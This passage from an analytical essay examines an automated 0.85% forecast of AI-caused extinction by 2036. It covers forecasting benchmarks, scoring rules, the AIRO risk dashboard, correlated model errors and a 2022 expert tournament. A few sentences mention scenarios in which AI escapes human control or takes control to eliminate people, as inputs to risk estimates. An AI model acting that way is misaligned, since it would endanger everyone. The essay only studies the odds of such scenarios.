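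ForecastBench reports results on a Brier Index, which subtracts the square root of the adjusted Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. According to Eclibra, the best systems scored 68.9 overall by October and the superforecasters 68.5, and the longest question had a horizon of one year. Even if some questions ran longer, no comparison with the superforecasters could have covered more than about two years by October, because their forecasts date from July 2024.

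That date is Good Judgment's main complaint in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the benchmark compares software that improves every month with people who answered once, mostly alone, two years earlier, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point is sound. The institute listed the old baseline first among its own caveats and planned a new round with people for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's separate piece, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, reports that some participants had expected the benchmark's design to produce an early AI "win" that had little to do with forecasting ability.

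The two sides also disagree about how well the questions test judgment. The institute thinks market questions are better for this, because they concern one-off events that a program can't predict by looking up a long series of data. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on these questions. Good Judgment replies that one of them was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which doesn't require deep judgment about unprecedented events.

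### Against the market price

On market questions, forecasters can see the market's own probability before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, Dominus (2026) examined how many entrants improved on that probability. Of the 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

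Without that allowance, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entrants that weren't clearly worse than the market. But other people had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so luck is a less convincing explanation than it would be for two names picked from 527. Cassi's system probably does improve on the market price, while most of its competitors would have done better by copying that price. Copying the displayed price would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index in August, compared with 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

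Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they had seen. This is slightly unfair to them, because the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one they saw and somewhat more accurate. The prices also vary in quality, since some questions come from Manifold, where people trade with play money, and others from Metaculus, where nobody trades.

The market for US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions is much more liquid, meaning that a lot of real money changes hands. The Financial Times compared an AI system with that market on decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, but its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on the market's own numbers, and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong. A live trial of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster also did not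 show that AI can beat the market. It covered 64 markets in August 2025, which *AI forecasting in 2026* says were too few to separate the system from the market consensus.

On liquid markets, the best systems have roughly matched the crowd, partly by consulting the market price. ForecastBench's own trial models, which have no access to news, scored 68.1 with that price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% to every question. A full system with search tools would surely lose less accuracy without the price, but a forecaster of extinction has no trustworthy price to start from, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end.

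### Why one sceptic changed his mind

De Neufville wrote in 2025 that even the strongest language models were no match for top human forecasters on political and social subjects, but in August 2026 he wrote that he thought they were close. He isn't a neutral observer, because he works with Preseen, whose forecaster came third in the spring cup, but readers can assess his reasons without trusting him.

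The models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which undermined his earlier suspicion that they couldn't produce insights near the frontier of knowledge. He also gives less weight than he once did to judgment, the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. People often rely on it, he argues, because proper analysis would be too difficult or take them too long. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

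De Neufville argues that software can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. This convincingly explains why bots do well at the Metaculus Cup, but it is also a reason to doubt their forecasts of extinction. A bot forecasting an Ethiopian election can use earlier elections and official results. Human extinction has no past cases to read about in any language, and the choice of base rate alone moved Freitas-Groff's starting figure by a factor of more than 3,000. The advantage that changed de Neufville's mind is therefore smallest on the question The Independent asked.

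### What a score can say about 0.85%

Even a forecaster with an excellent average may be badly wrong about very small probabilities, because ordinary scores hardly register them. Here is what three forecasts of the same event would earn. (For the Brier score lower is better; for the log score, closer to zero is better.)

| Forecast | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't happen | Log score if it happens |
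|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 0.85% | 0.00007 | 0.983 | −0.009 | −4.77 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |

When an unlikely event doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case, the Brier scores for forecasts of 0.1% and 0.85% differ by only 0.00007. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters by about 0.0047 per question after adjustment. That lead is about 66 times as large as the difference between the two forecasts' scores, yet it is still well within the margins of error. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of eight on every tiny probability in a tournament without a noticeable effect on their score.

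The log score is better than the Brier score at penalizing forecasts that understate a small risk. If the true chance is 0.85%, answering either 0.1% or 10% scores worse on average than answering 0.85%. The extra loss from answering 0.1% is about a seventh of the extra loss from answering 10% under the log score, but only about a 150th under the Brier score.

But the log score also gives contestants a reason to avoid very small numbers. On Metaculus's scale, lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% gains 0.9 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 230 points if it does. Many bots therefore have a fixed minimum forecast. A bot that never goes below 1% can still win, even though it gives the same forecast for a one-in-a-million event as for a one-in-a-hundred event.

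Low-probability questions are common. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But "under 5%" includes both 4% and 0.04%, and the argument about extinction is over differences that large.

### Counting questions

A more direct check looks at calibration. Collect all the questions to which a forecaster gave about 0.85% and count how many of the events happened. If such events really happen at a rate *r*, and the questions are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in *n* questions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 0.85%, one needs enough questions to push that chance down to 5%:

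(1 − 0.0085)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9915 ≈ 351

So for a rate of 0.85%, it takes 351 independent questions with no occurrences. The same calculation gives 29 questions for a rate of 10% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. If there is one occurrence, the number needed for 0.85% rises to 557.

Among 351 events that each have a 0.85% chance, about three should happen. If 0.85% were exactly right, a forecaster would see none of them happen only one time in twenty, so seeing none would suggest that the forecasts had been too high. The test can rule out a rate above 0.85%, which is the possibility that would concern a worried person. Showing that 0.85% is right, and that 0.3% or 2% is wrong, would take considerably more questions.

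The Metaculus Cup is far too small to test probabilities this low. If a bot correctly gave 0.85% to each of about 60 questions, there would still be a 60% chance that none of the events happened. If the true rate were 0.1%, that chance would be 94%, so seeing no events would do little to show which figure was right.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers a much larger collection of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. A million questions could easily include several thousand with probabilities below 1%. However, these forecasts came from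 crowds of people, so a bot's accuracy would have to be tested separately.

The questions may also not be independent. Fifty questions about whether various governments will fall this month may all depend on one financial crisis, in which case they count for far fewer than fifty. Pooling the questions also assumes that the forecaster is about equally good at all of them. Someone could be perfectly calibrated on 350 unlikely resignations, earthquakes and sporting upsets and still be wrong by a factor of ten about AI, and the total would not show it.

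### Ten years ahead

None of the forecasts scored above ran for close to ten years. Language models that can forecast competently are only a few years old, so none has made a live ten-year forecast that has reached its end date. If someone put 350 suitable ten-year questions to a forecaster this week, the results would not be known until 2036, when The Independent's forecast expires.

Asking a model in 2026 what it would have predicted in 2016 is not a reliable test of its forecasting, because its training data includes what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that compared forecasts from models told to disregard an outcome in their training data with forecasts from models that had no information about it, and found a 52% gap in Brier score. The synthesis also questions several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because they relied on questions that had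 already resolved and the answers may have leaked into the research.

There is still a reasonable case that short-term forecasting skill carries over to long horizons. The systems do well on elections, interest rates, papal travel and football, which suggests a general ability to weigh evidence more than expertise in any one field. A ten-year forecast also depends partly on shorter ones. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2030s should have views about next year's capabilities, accidents and laws, and anyone can score those. Nobody has a track record of ten-year forecasts of human extinction, so anyone who dismisses accuracy on short-term questions has to rely on forecasters who haven't been tested on anything.

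The last of these arguments seems the best, but it supports only a preference between forecasters. It doesn't show that the preferred forecaster is accurate ten years ahead. Small errors grow with time. Suppose a forecaster believes that some measure of AI ability rises by 50% a year when it rises by 60%. After one year the true value is about 7% above the forecast, an error that would barely lower a tournament score. After ten years the true value is 91% above the forecast.

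Success at forecasting one subject does not guarantee success at another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by predicting technical progress, often by extrapolating trends even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo argues that their methods work less well on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly shape the future of AI. The example given is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an old set of predictions that was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Todd found that superforecasters, who are good at politics, underestimated AI. A ten-year forecast of extinction needs both kinds of skill because it depends on what AI can do and how governments and companies respond.

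Human forecasters' track record doesn't settle whether to trust superforecasters or subject experts. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### A forecast that nobody could mark wrong

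If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so every score ever given to a forecast of human extinction will come from a world where people survived.

This breaks the property that makes scoring rules useful. With the Brier score, only the surviving worlds contribute, so the average penalty that a forecaster can expect to receive is

(1 − *p*)*q*²

This penalty is smallest when the forecast *q* is zero, whatever the true probability *p*. Someone who cares only about their score should always answer 0%, and anyone who has done so throughout history has a perfect record on the question. A developer who tuned a forecaster on such questions would train it to give low probabilities whatever the actual risk. An alternative is to score people on how closely they match a trusted group's forecasts, but this measures agreement, and the group could be wrong.

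Even survival until September 2036 would be only weak evidence that the pessimists were wrong. Suppose somebody now thinks the automated forecaster's 0.85% and the 10% that Hubinger gave as a minimum are equally likely to be right. Those figures imply survival probabilities of 99.15% and 90%, so after ten years without extinction, that person should favour the lower figure by only 52% to 48%.

People can score forecasts of intermediate events, such as whether AI systems escape human control in tests or whether countries agree on limits. These events are worth forecasting, and a person who keeps getting them wrong deserves less trust on the question of extinction. But estimating the probability of extinction also requires estimating how likely such events are to lead to it, and people cannot score that estimate.

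### Alexander's list of open tests

In November 2026 Alexander took it as established that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters at traditional questions, which is a slightly stronger claim than the summer results against the Pros support. He was interested in how fast that success declines as the questions become less traditional. After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, he listed several things that researchers still need to test.

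He begins with conditional forecasts, which automated systems did badly at about a year earlier. The institute is preparing an experiment that should measure their current ability within a few months. Its result may be the most important one to watch for judging forecasts of extinction, because estimating the chance of a chain of steps leading to extinction consists almost entirely of making conditional forecasts.

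Forecasters of both kinds have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, although their methods work well on other subjects. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that AI is a special case. If those experts are wrong, the best forecasters are weakest on the subject The Independent asked about.

Alexander also asks whether AI can make *causal* forecasts, which are easy to confuse with conditional ones. A forecaster might correctly predict that the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because a bad economy would help them win and would then continue. That forecast gives no reason to vote either way. The same confusion can arise over whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of extinction. Governments are most likely to order a pause after something frightening has happened, so worlds with a pause could be more dangerous than worlds without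 one even if pausing helps.

One remedy is to ask about every combination of the relevant circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the circumstance being studied. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for any panel of people, but a machine could cover them with some extra computing. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works.

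Testing it in the real world is hard because history can't be rerun, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, then compare the forecasts with what happened. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to predict than a game, but he thinks accuracy might fall similarly in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. The same method could test forecasts of very small probabilities, because a researcher can replay one position thousands of times and count how often a thriving civilisation collapses.

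## A second automated forecast: the AIRO dashboard

Those experiments will not produce results for some time, so the obvious way to check one automated forecast is to compare it with others on a similar question. On 11 September 2026, the same month The Independent covered the subject, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which four language models forecast catastrophes.

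The institute uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. It takes at most one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the project's page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The exercise is repeated every week.

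All four models answer the same questions. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts, which is halfway between the middle two.

The index measures general ability, so a model can get onto the dashboard by improving at mathematics or programming without getting better at forecasting. To argue that the results can be trusted, the institute relies on ForecastBench, where the best systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters. It says only that this gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may now be state of the art, which seems about right. The system that led ForecastBench in July came from Cassi AI, and its results don't automatically apply to AIRO's four models.

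The institute's main question is about a global catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of the world's population. Extinction is not among the outcomes it lists. A narrower version of the question covers only catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause", meaning roughly the direct one. Forecasters might interpret that phrase differently. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, one forecaster might blame the AI and another the terrorists.

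AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend). An incident can reach a given level of severity through deaths, illness or economic damage, and 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion in damage. A cyberattack could therefore reach the threshold without killing anyone if it did enough economic damage.

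### The forecasts of 10 September

The models gave these answers the day before the launch:

| Horizon | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

AI accounts for about a quarter of the total risk over the next 12 months and about 70% of it by 2050. These shares are approximate, because the medians for different questions may come from different models. In these forecasts, AI apparently becomes more dangerous than nuclear war, natural pandemics and everything else combined, though not for some years.

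The cumulative figures hide an interesting pattern, which appears once they are converted into yearly risks. If the hazard stays level within each period, the AI column implies the following:

| Period | Average yearly risk of an AI-caused catastrophe |
|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| September 2027 to the end of 2030 | 0.14%, or about 1 in 720 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29%, or about 1 in 350 |
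| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14%, or about 1 in 720 |

The risk rises steeply, peaks somewhere between 2031 and 2050, and then halves. This shape makes sense if the transition to very powerful AI is the dangerous part and people who survive it are safer afterwards. The forecasts may reflect this reasoning, or the models may simply have generated a plausible-looking number for each date.

The 6% for 2050 is the median of four models' forecasts, which ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). For the median to be 6%, the middle two forecasts must add up to 12%. Neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5's forecast. The median would still be 6% if Opus 5 had answered one in a million. The mean of the four would be about 5.25%. The institute's panel of human experts gave 2% for a similar question.

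The AIRO dashboard also includes a forecast of the probability that AI disempowers humanity. The institute's launch announcement covers only some of the forecasts and omits this one. The forecast would matter for a comparison with The Independent's estimate if the newspaper's question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

### Comparing AIRO with 0.85%

The Independent's forecast ends in September 2036, between two of AIRO's dates. It also concerns extinction, while AIRO's concerns a catastrophe. Comparing the two therefore requires adjusting for both the date and the event.

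For the date, assume that the yearly hazard is constant from the start of 2031 to the end of 2050. AIRO's figures imply a 99.53% chance of getting to the end of 2030 without an AI-caused catastrophe and a 94% chance of getting to the end of 2050. The yearly hazard between those dates is then

1 − (0.94 / 0.9953)^(1/20) ≈ 0.29%

September 2036 comes about 5.7 years after the end of 2030, so the chance of a catastrophe by then is

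1 − 0.9953 × (1 − 0.0029)^5.7 ≈ 2.1%

The Independent's 0.85% is about 0.4 times the dashboard's 2.1%, so the two forecasts are consistent if about four in ten AI-caused catastrophes would go on to kill everyone.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant hazard within each period. That assumption makes the yearly risk double implausibly on 1 January 2031, from 0.14% to 0.29%. A gradual rise through the 2030s and 2040s would put more of the risk after 2036. An early peak would put more of it before 2036, perhaps because the most dangerous systems arrive around 2032 and people then learn to manage them. All three paths below match AIRO's published figures for 2030 and 2050.

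| Yearly hazard from 2031 to 2050 | Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by September 2036 | Share that must be extinctions to give 0.85% |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0.14% to 0.43% | 1.5% | 57% |
| Stays at 0.29% | 2.1% | 41% |
| Falls steadily from 0.43% to 0.14% | 2.7% | 32% |

Whether four in ten is plausible depends on the sort of catastrophe one imagines. An AI-designed disease or an automated war that kills a tenth of humanity would probably leave survivors on islands, in remote valleys and in countries that closed their borders in time. An AI system that had taken control and aimed to get rid of people could keep going until none were left. Someone who mostly fears the first kind might put the share at one in twenty, and AIRO's 2.1% would then imply about a 0.1% chance of extinction, an eighth of The Independent's figure. Someone who mostly fears the second kind could easily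 accept four in ten or more. To anyone who gives both kinds real weight, 40% looks rather high, which would make The Independent's forecaster the more pessimistic of the two.

The short-term figures support this reading. Spread evenly over ten years, 0.85% means a risk of about 1 in 1,170 in the first year. AIRO's models put the chance of a catastrophe of any size at only 1 in 10,000 over the same 12 months, and extinction can't be likelier than catastrophe. The two forecasts are compatible only if The Independent's forecast places most of the risk late in the decade. If the risk rose in a straight line from zero, it would be 1 in 11,700 in the first year. That is just below AIRO's figure, so the forecasts would be compatible only if nearly every catastrophe in that year were an extinction.

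AIRO's models may disagree enough to change whether their forecasts are compatible with The Independent's. Suppose Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both gave the median forecast of 0.47% for 2030 and differed only about 2050. With a constant hazard after 2030, GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% for 2050 implies a 2.5% chance of catastrophe by September 2036, while Opus 5's 1.5% implies 0.76%. On these assumptions, Opus 5's forecast would contradict The Independent's, because its probability for the death of a tenth of humanity would be lower than The Independent's 0.85% for the death of everyone.

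Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, about five times the chance that AIRO's figures imply for catastrophe, the broader event. The two estimates conflict whatever share of catastrophes would be extinctions, because extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe.

### What faster progress does to the forecast

AIRO's models also forecast how the risk would change if AI progressed faster than expected. Each model first forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming the top score reaches its own 75th percentile (a score with a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, by that model's estimate). Under that assumption, the models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Multiplying the headline figure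 of 0.47% by that factor gives about 0.67%.

A 42% increase is a large response to a surprise in one set of test scores over six months. The models seem to use the score to predict how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive, which is reasonable because rapid progress over six months makes rapid progress in 2028 more likely.

There is a simple check on whether such forecasts make sense together. Fast and slow progress are equally likely if the dividing line is the median, and the risks in the two cases must average out to the overall risk. If the fast case is 1.42 times the average, the slow case has to be about 0.58 times, or 0.27%. A model that raised its forecast for fast progress and left it unchanged for slow progress would be contradicting itself. (The check is approximate, because a 75th-percentile score only stands in for the whole faster half.)

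This is worth doing because Alexander reported that earlier AI systems were weak at conditional questions. AIRO's models are newer, but until the institute's next experiment has results, the direction of the 1.42 deserves more trust than its size.

### Whether the same model gives the same answer twice

Some of the small changes on a dashboard that updates weekly will be noise, because a language model often gives different answers to the same question. Frequent updates can still lead people to read meaning into those changes.

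In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question set no date by which this would happen, and the models had no web access. He asked it five times at every reasoning setting each model offers. Only about 54% of the variation in single answers reflected stable differences between models and settings, and the rest was change from one run to the next. Averaging five runs raised the stable share to 85%. The main cause given for the risk was the same across all runs in only 72% of cases.

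More reasoning did not change the models' best guess much, but it widened the range around it. At maximum effort, the top of their 90% intervals was 2.7 percentage points higher than at medium effort.

Price made a bigger difference. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be the most capable. AIRO chooses its models by capability and so will replace them as stronger ones appear. If stronger models produce higher estimates, the dashboard's forecast could rise even when nothing in the world has changed. Readers can partly guard against this because the institute publishes each model's forecast separately. Running a retired model alongside its replacement for a few weeks would be a better safeguard.

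Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models labelled material using differently phrased instructions with the same meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points, depending on which of the other phrasings served as the comparison. Swapping in synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. These sizes may not carry over to forecasting, but relying on a single phrasing is plainly a risk. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that forecasting accuracy also depended on how the prompt framed the problem.

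### What the news does to a forecast

The same paper found that giving models recent news sometimes made their forecasts worse. The causes included relying too much on rumours, giving too much weight to the latest events, and "definition drift", in which the model gradually answers a different question from the one asked. The coverage of Hubinger's statement could easily cause definition drift because its deadline shifts.

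In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how news affected the forecasts of small, freely available models, using 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. Running the same system twice changed its forecasts by an average of 6 percentage points. Adding news had a much larger effect, raising one model's average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. Instructions to consider base rates and discount speculation, together with a stricter filter on articles, lowered the average to 39%, but answering 15% to every question would still have scored better.

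The likely explanation is that news is mostly about things that might happen. Journalists write about whether a government will fall when somebody thinks it could, and they write few articles about governments in no danger. Similarly, a forecaster searching for pages on AI and extinction will find many from people who are worried. This could push a forecast up, while the instruction in some systems to correct for sensational coverage would push it down. Nobody outside knows which effect was stronger in The Independent's system.

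Search can still help automated forecasters. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found no benefit from it, or even some harm, but report that more advanced search was critical to their own system's accuracy on many markets. Models much larger than Lu and Zhang's presumably also judge sources better, but even leading models are easy to mislead. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that a single false news report often reversed their forecasts, and did so far more often than a genuine report.

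### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Broad agreement between AIRO's models and The Independent's forecaster adds little evidence unless their mistakes are unrelated.

Language models give suspiciously similar answers on AI risk. The median answer in Kauk's study was 10.0%, and 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 90% of their answers fell between 0% and 70%. The models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers', and those from models released after early March 2026 varied even less.

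Kauk doesn't think the models reached 10% independently. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and the survey question and its published results may well have been in their training data. In Opper's poll, the list of preset answers looked like a possible reason so many models chose 10%, but Kauk's models could answer to any number of decimal places and still clustered around 10%. Models of the same general kind give 10% for an undated question about extinction or disempowerment and 0.47% for a dated one about mass death. Both answers could be right, since the events and periods differ so much, but a report of "what AI thinks" about the risk could cite either figure.

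On ordinary questions the pattern is similar. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. All three also tended to give too high a probability that things would happen. By the same formula that applied to the 108 searches, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth

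3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. Asking three companies' models is only slightly better than asking one.

However, that correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two perfect forecasters who both gave 70% to an event that then failed to happen would have identical errors because of bad luck, though neither made a mistake. His models were fairly old and had no web search. Some had probably seen the outcomes in training, but leaving out the questions where he suspected this barely changed the correlation.

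Forecasts from newer models with search cluster in much the same way. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, all at the forecasting start-up Mantic, gave five models the same research on 113 questions. The forecasts of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were very similar, while those of Grok 4 and a model Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every permitted way of combining five forecasts. The best combination used two from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, even though Grok was only third best on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other could take its place.

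An old result in statistics explains why. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of their average equals

the average of their squared errors − the average of their squared distances from the mean forecast

Suppose two forecasters give 20% and 40% to an event that doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 percentage points from the mean of 30%, so the second term is 0.01 and the combined forecast has a squared error of 0.09. If both had said 30%, the second term would have been zero and combining them would not have reduced the error, so a team needs members who are accurate and who disagree.

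By this standard AIRO's line-up looks narrow, with two models from each of two companies and none from Google, xAI or any Chinese developer. Adding models indiscriminately wouldn't help, since Wilson found that in the summer's contest against professional forecasters, teams of 30 or more bots did worse than a team of the best ten. Replacing one of the four with a good model that tends to disagree with the others might help, but the Mantic study doesn't show by how much for questions like these. It raised every combined forecast below 5% to 5%, so 0.85% and 0.01% would both have become 5%.

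### How much the two forecasts confirm each other

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks The Independent's 0.85% is equally likely to be about right or badly wrong, and a second forecaster then broadly agrees with it. If the figure is right, assume the second forecaster would agree 80% of the time. If it is wrong and the two forecasters' mistakes are unrelated, assume the second would agree only 20% of the time, by chance. Agreement then raises confidence in the 0.85% from 50% to 80%. But if the two share most of their mistakes, the second might agree 70% of the time even when the figure is wrong, and agreement raises confidence only to 53%.

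The figure for AIRO and The Independent's forecaster is probably nearer to 53%. Most automated forecasters run on models from a handful of companies, and The Independent's may well use one of AIRO's four. Even if it doesn't, its model was trained on much of the same text. The agreement between the two forecasts is also loose. Comparing them requires guessing how the risk changes over time and how many catastrophes would end in extinction, and depending on those guesses, the forecasts can match or differ by a factor of eight.

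The two forecasts may not be based on separate research. AIRO's models searched the web on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, so they could have retrieved the same articles as The Independent's system. If that system ran later in the month, it could also have retrieved AIRO's results. Each AIRO model submits its main sources, so comparing these with a list of the pages used for the 0.85% estimate would show how much the sources overlap.

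## Surveys, tournaments and markets

Language models learn from text that includes people's estimates of the risk from AI, and most of the well-known estimates come from a few studies. The median answers in those studies range from 0.0001% to 25%, partly because the studies covered different events over different periods and partly because the groups surveyed disagree about the risk.

### The 2022 tournament

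From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or threats to humanity in general. They worked through four stages, refining their own forecasts in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

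One set of questions asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000. The median answers were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100.

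The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 conflicts with The Independent's 0.85% for the next ten years, because extinction by September 2036 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. The AI experts' answers are compatible with 0.85% only if more than three-quarters of the risk they saw before 2050 falls before the autumn of 2036.

Only 29 AI experts answered, so their median is rather uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 95% confidence intervals for the 2100 figures as 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters.

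Answers varied widely within each group. The highest superforecaster's estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty. For 2030, the experts' answers spanned a factor of about ten billion. Half of the superforecasters were below their group's median of 0.38%, some by factors of many thousands, so the median does not represent a consensus.

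Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. This argument applies mainly to extinction and much less to catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Dividing their 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2.13% suggests they expected about 18% of such catastrophes to end in extinction.

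For these questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at this gave a median estimate of only 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The most careful people may have seen less risk, or people who are good at guessing a sceptical group's opinion may tend to share it.

Some participants were unimpressed. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and another complained that the organisers had spread the arguments too thinly over 59 questions. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, giving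 anyone unsure what to answer an obvious number to start from.

In a test on members of the public, the form of the question greatly changed the answers. People asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others gave odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Specialists are more used to small probabilities, so their answers would presumably change less, but nobody ran the same test on them.

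### How its AI forecasts turned out

The two main groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but they differed on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
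|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' advantage is probably nearer to the two- to fourfold differences in the separate rows than to the 65-fold difference between the products of the columns. Multiplying each column gives the superforecasters about 1 chance in 32,000 of getting all four right and the experts about 1 in 500, but this assumes that the four results are unrelated. Faster-than-expected improvement in language models would by itself produce all four.

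Both the experts and the superforecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect new technology in general to arrive quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

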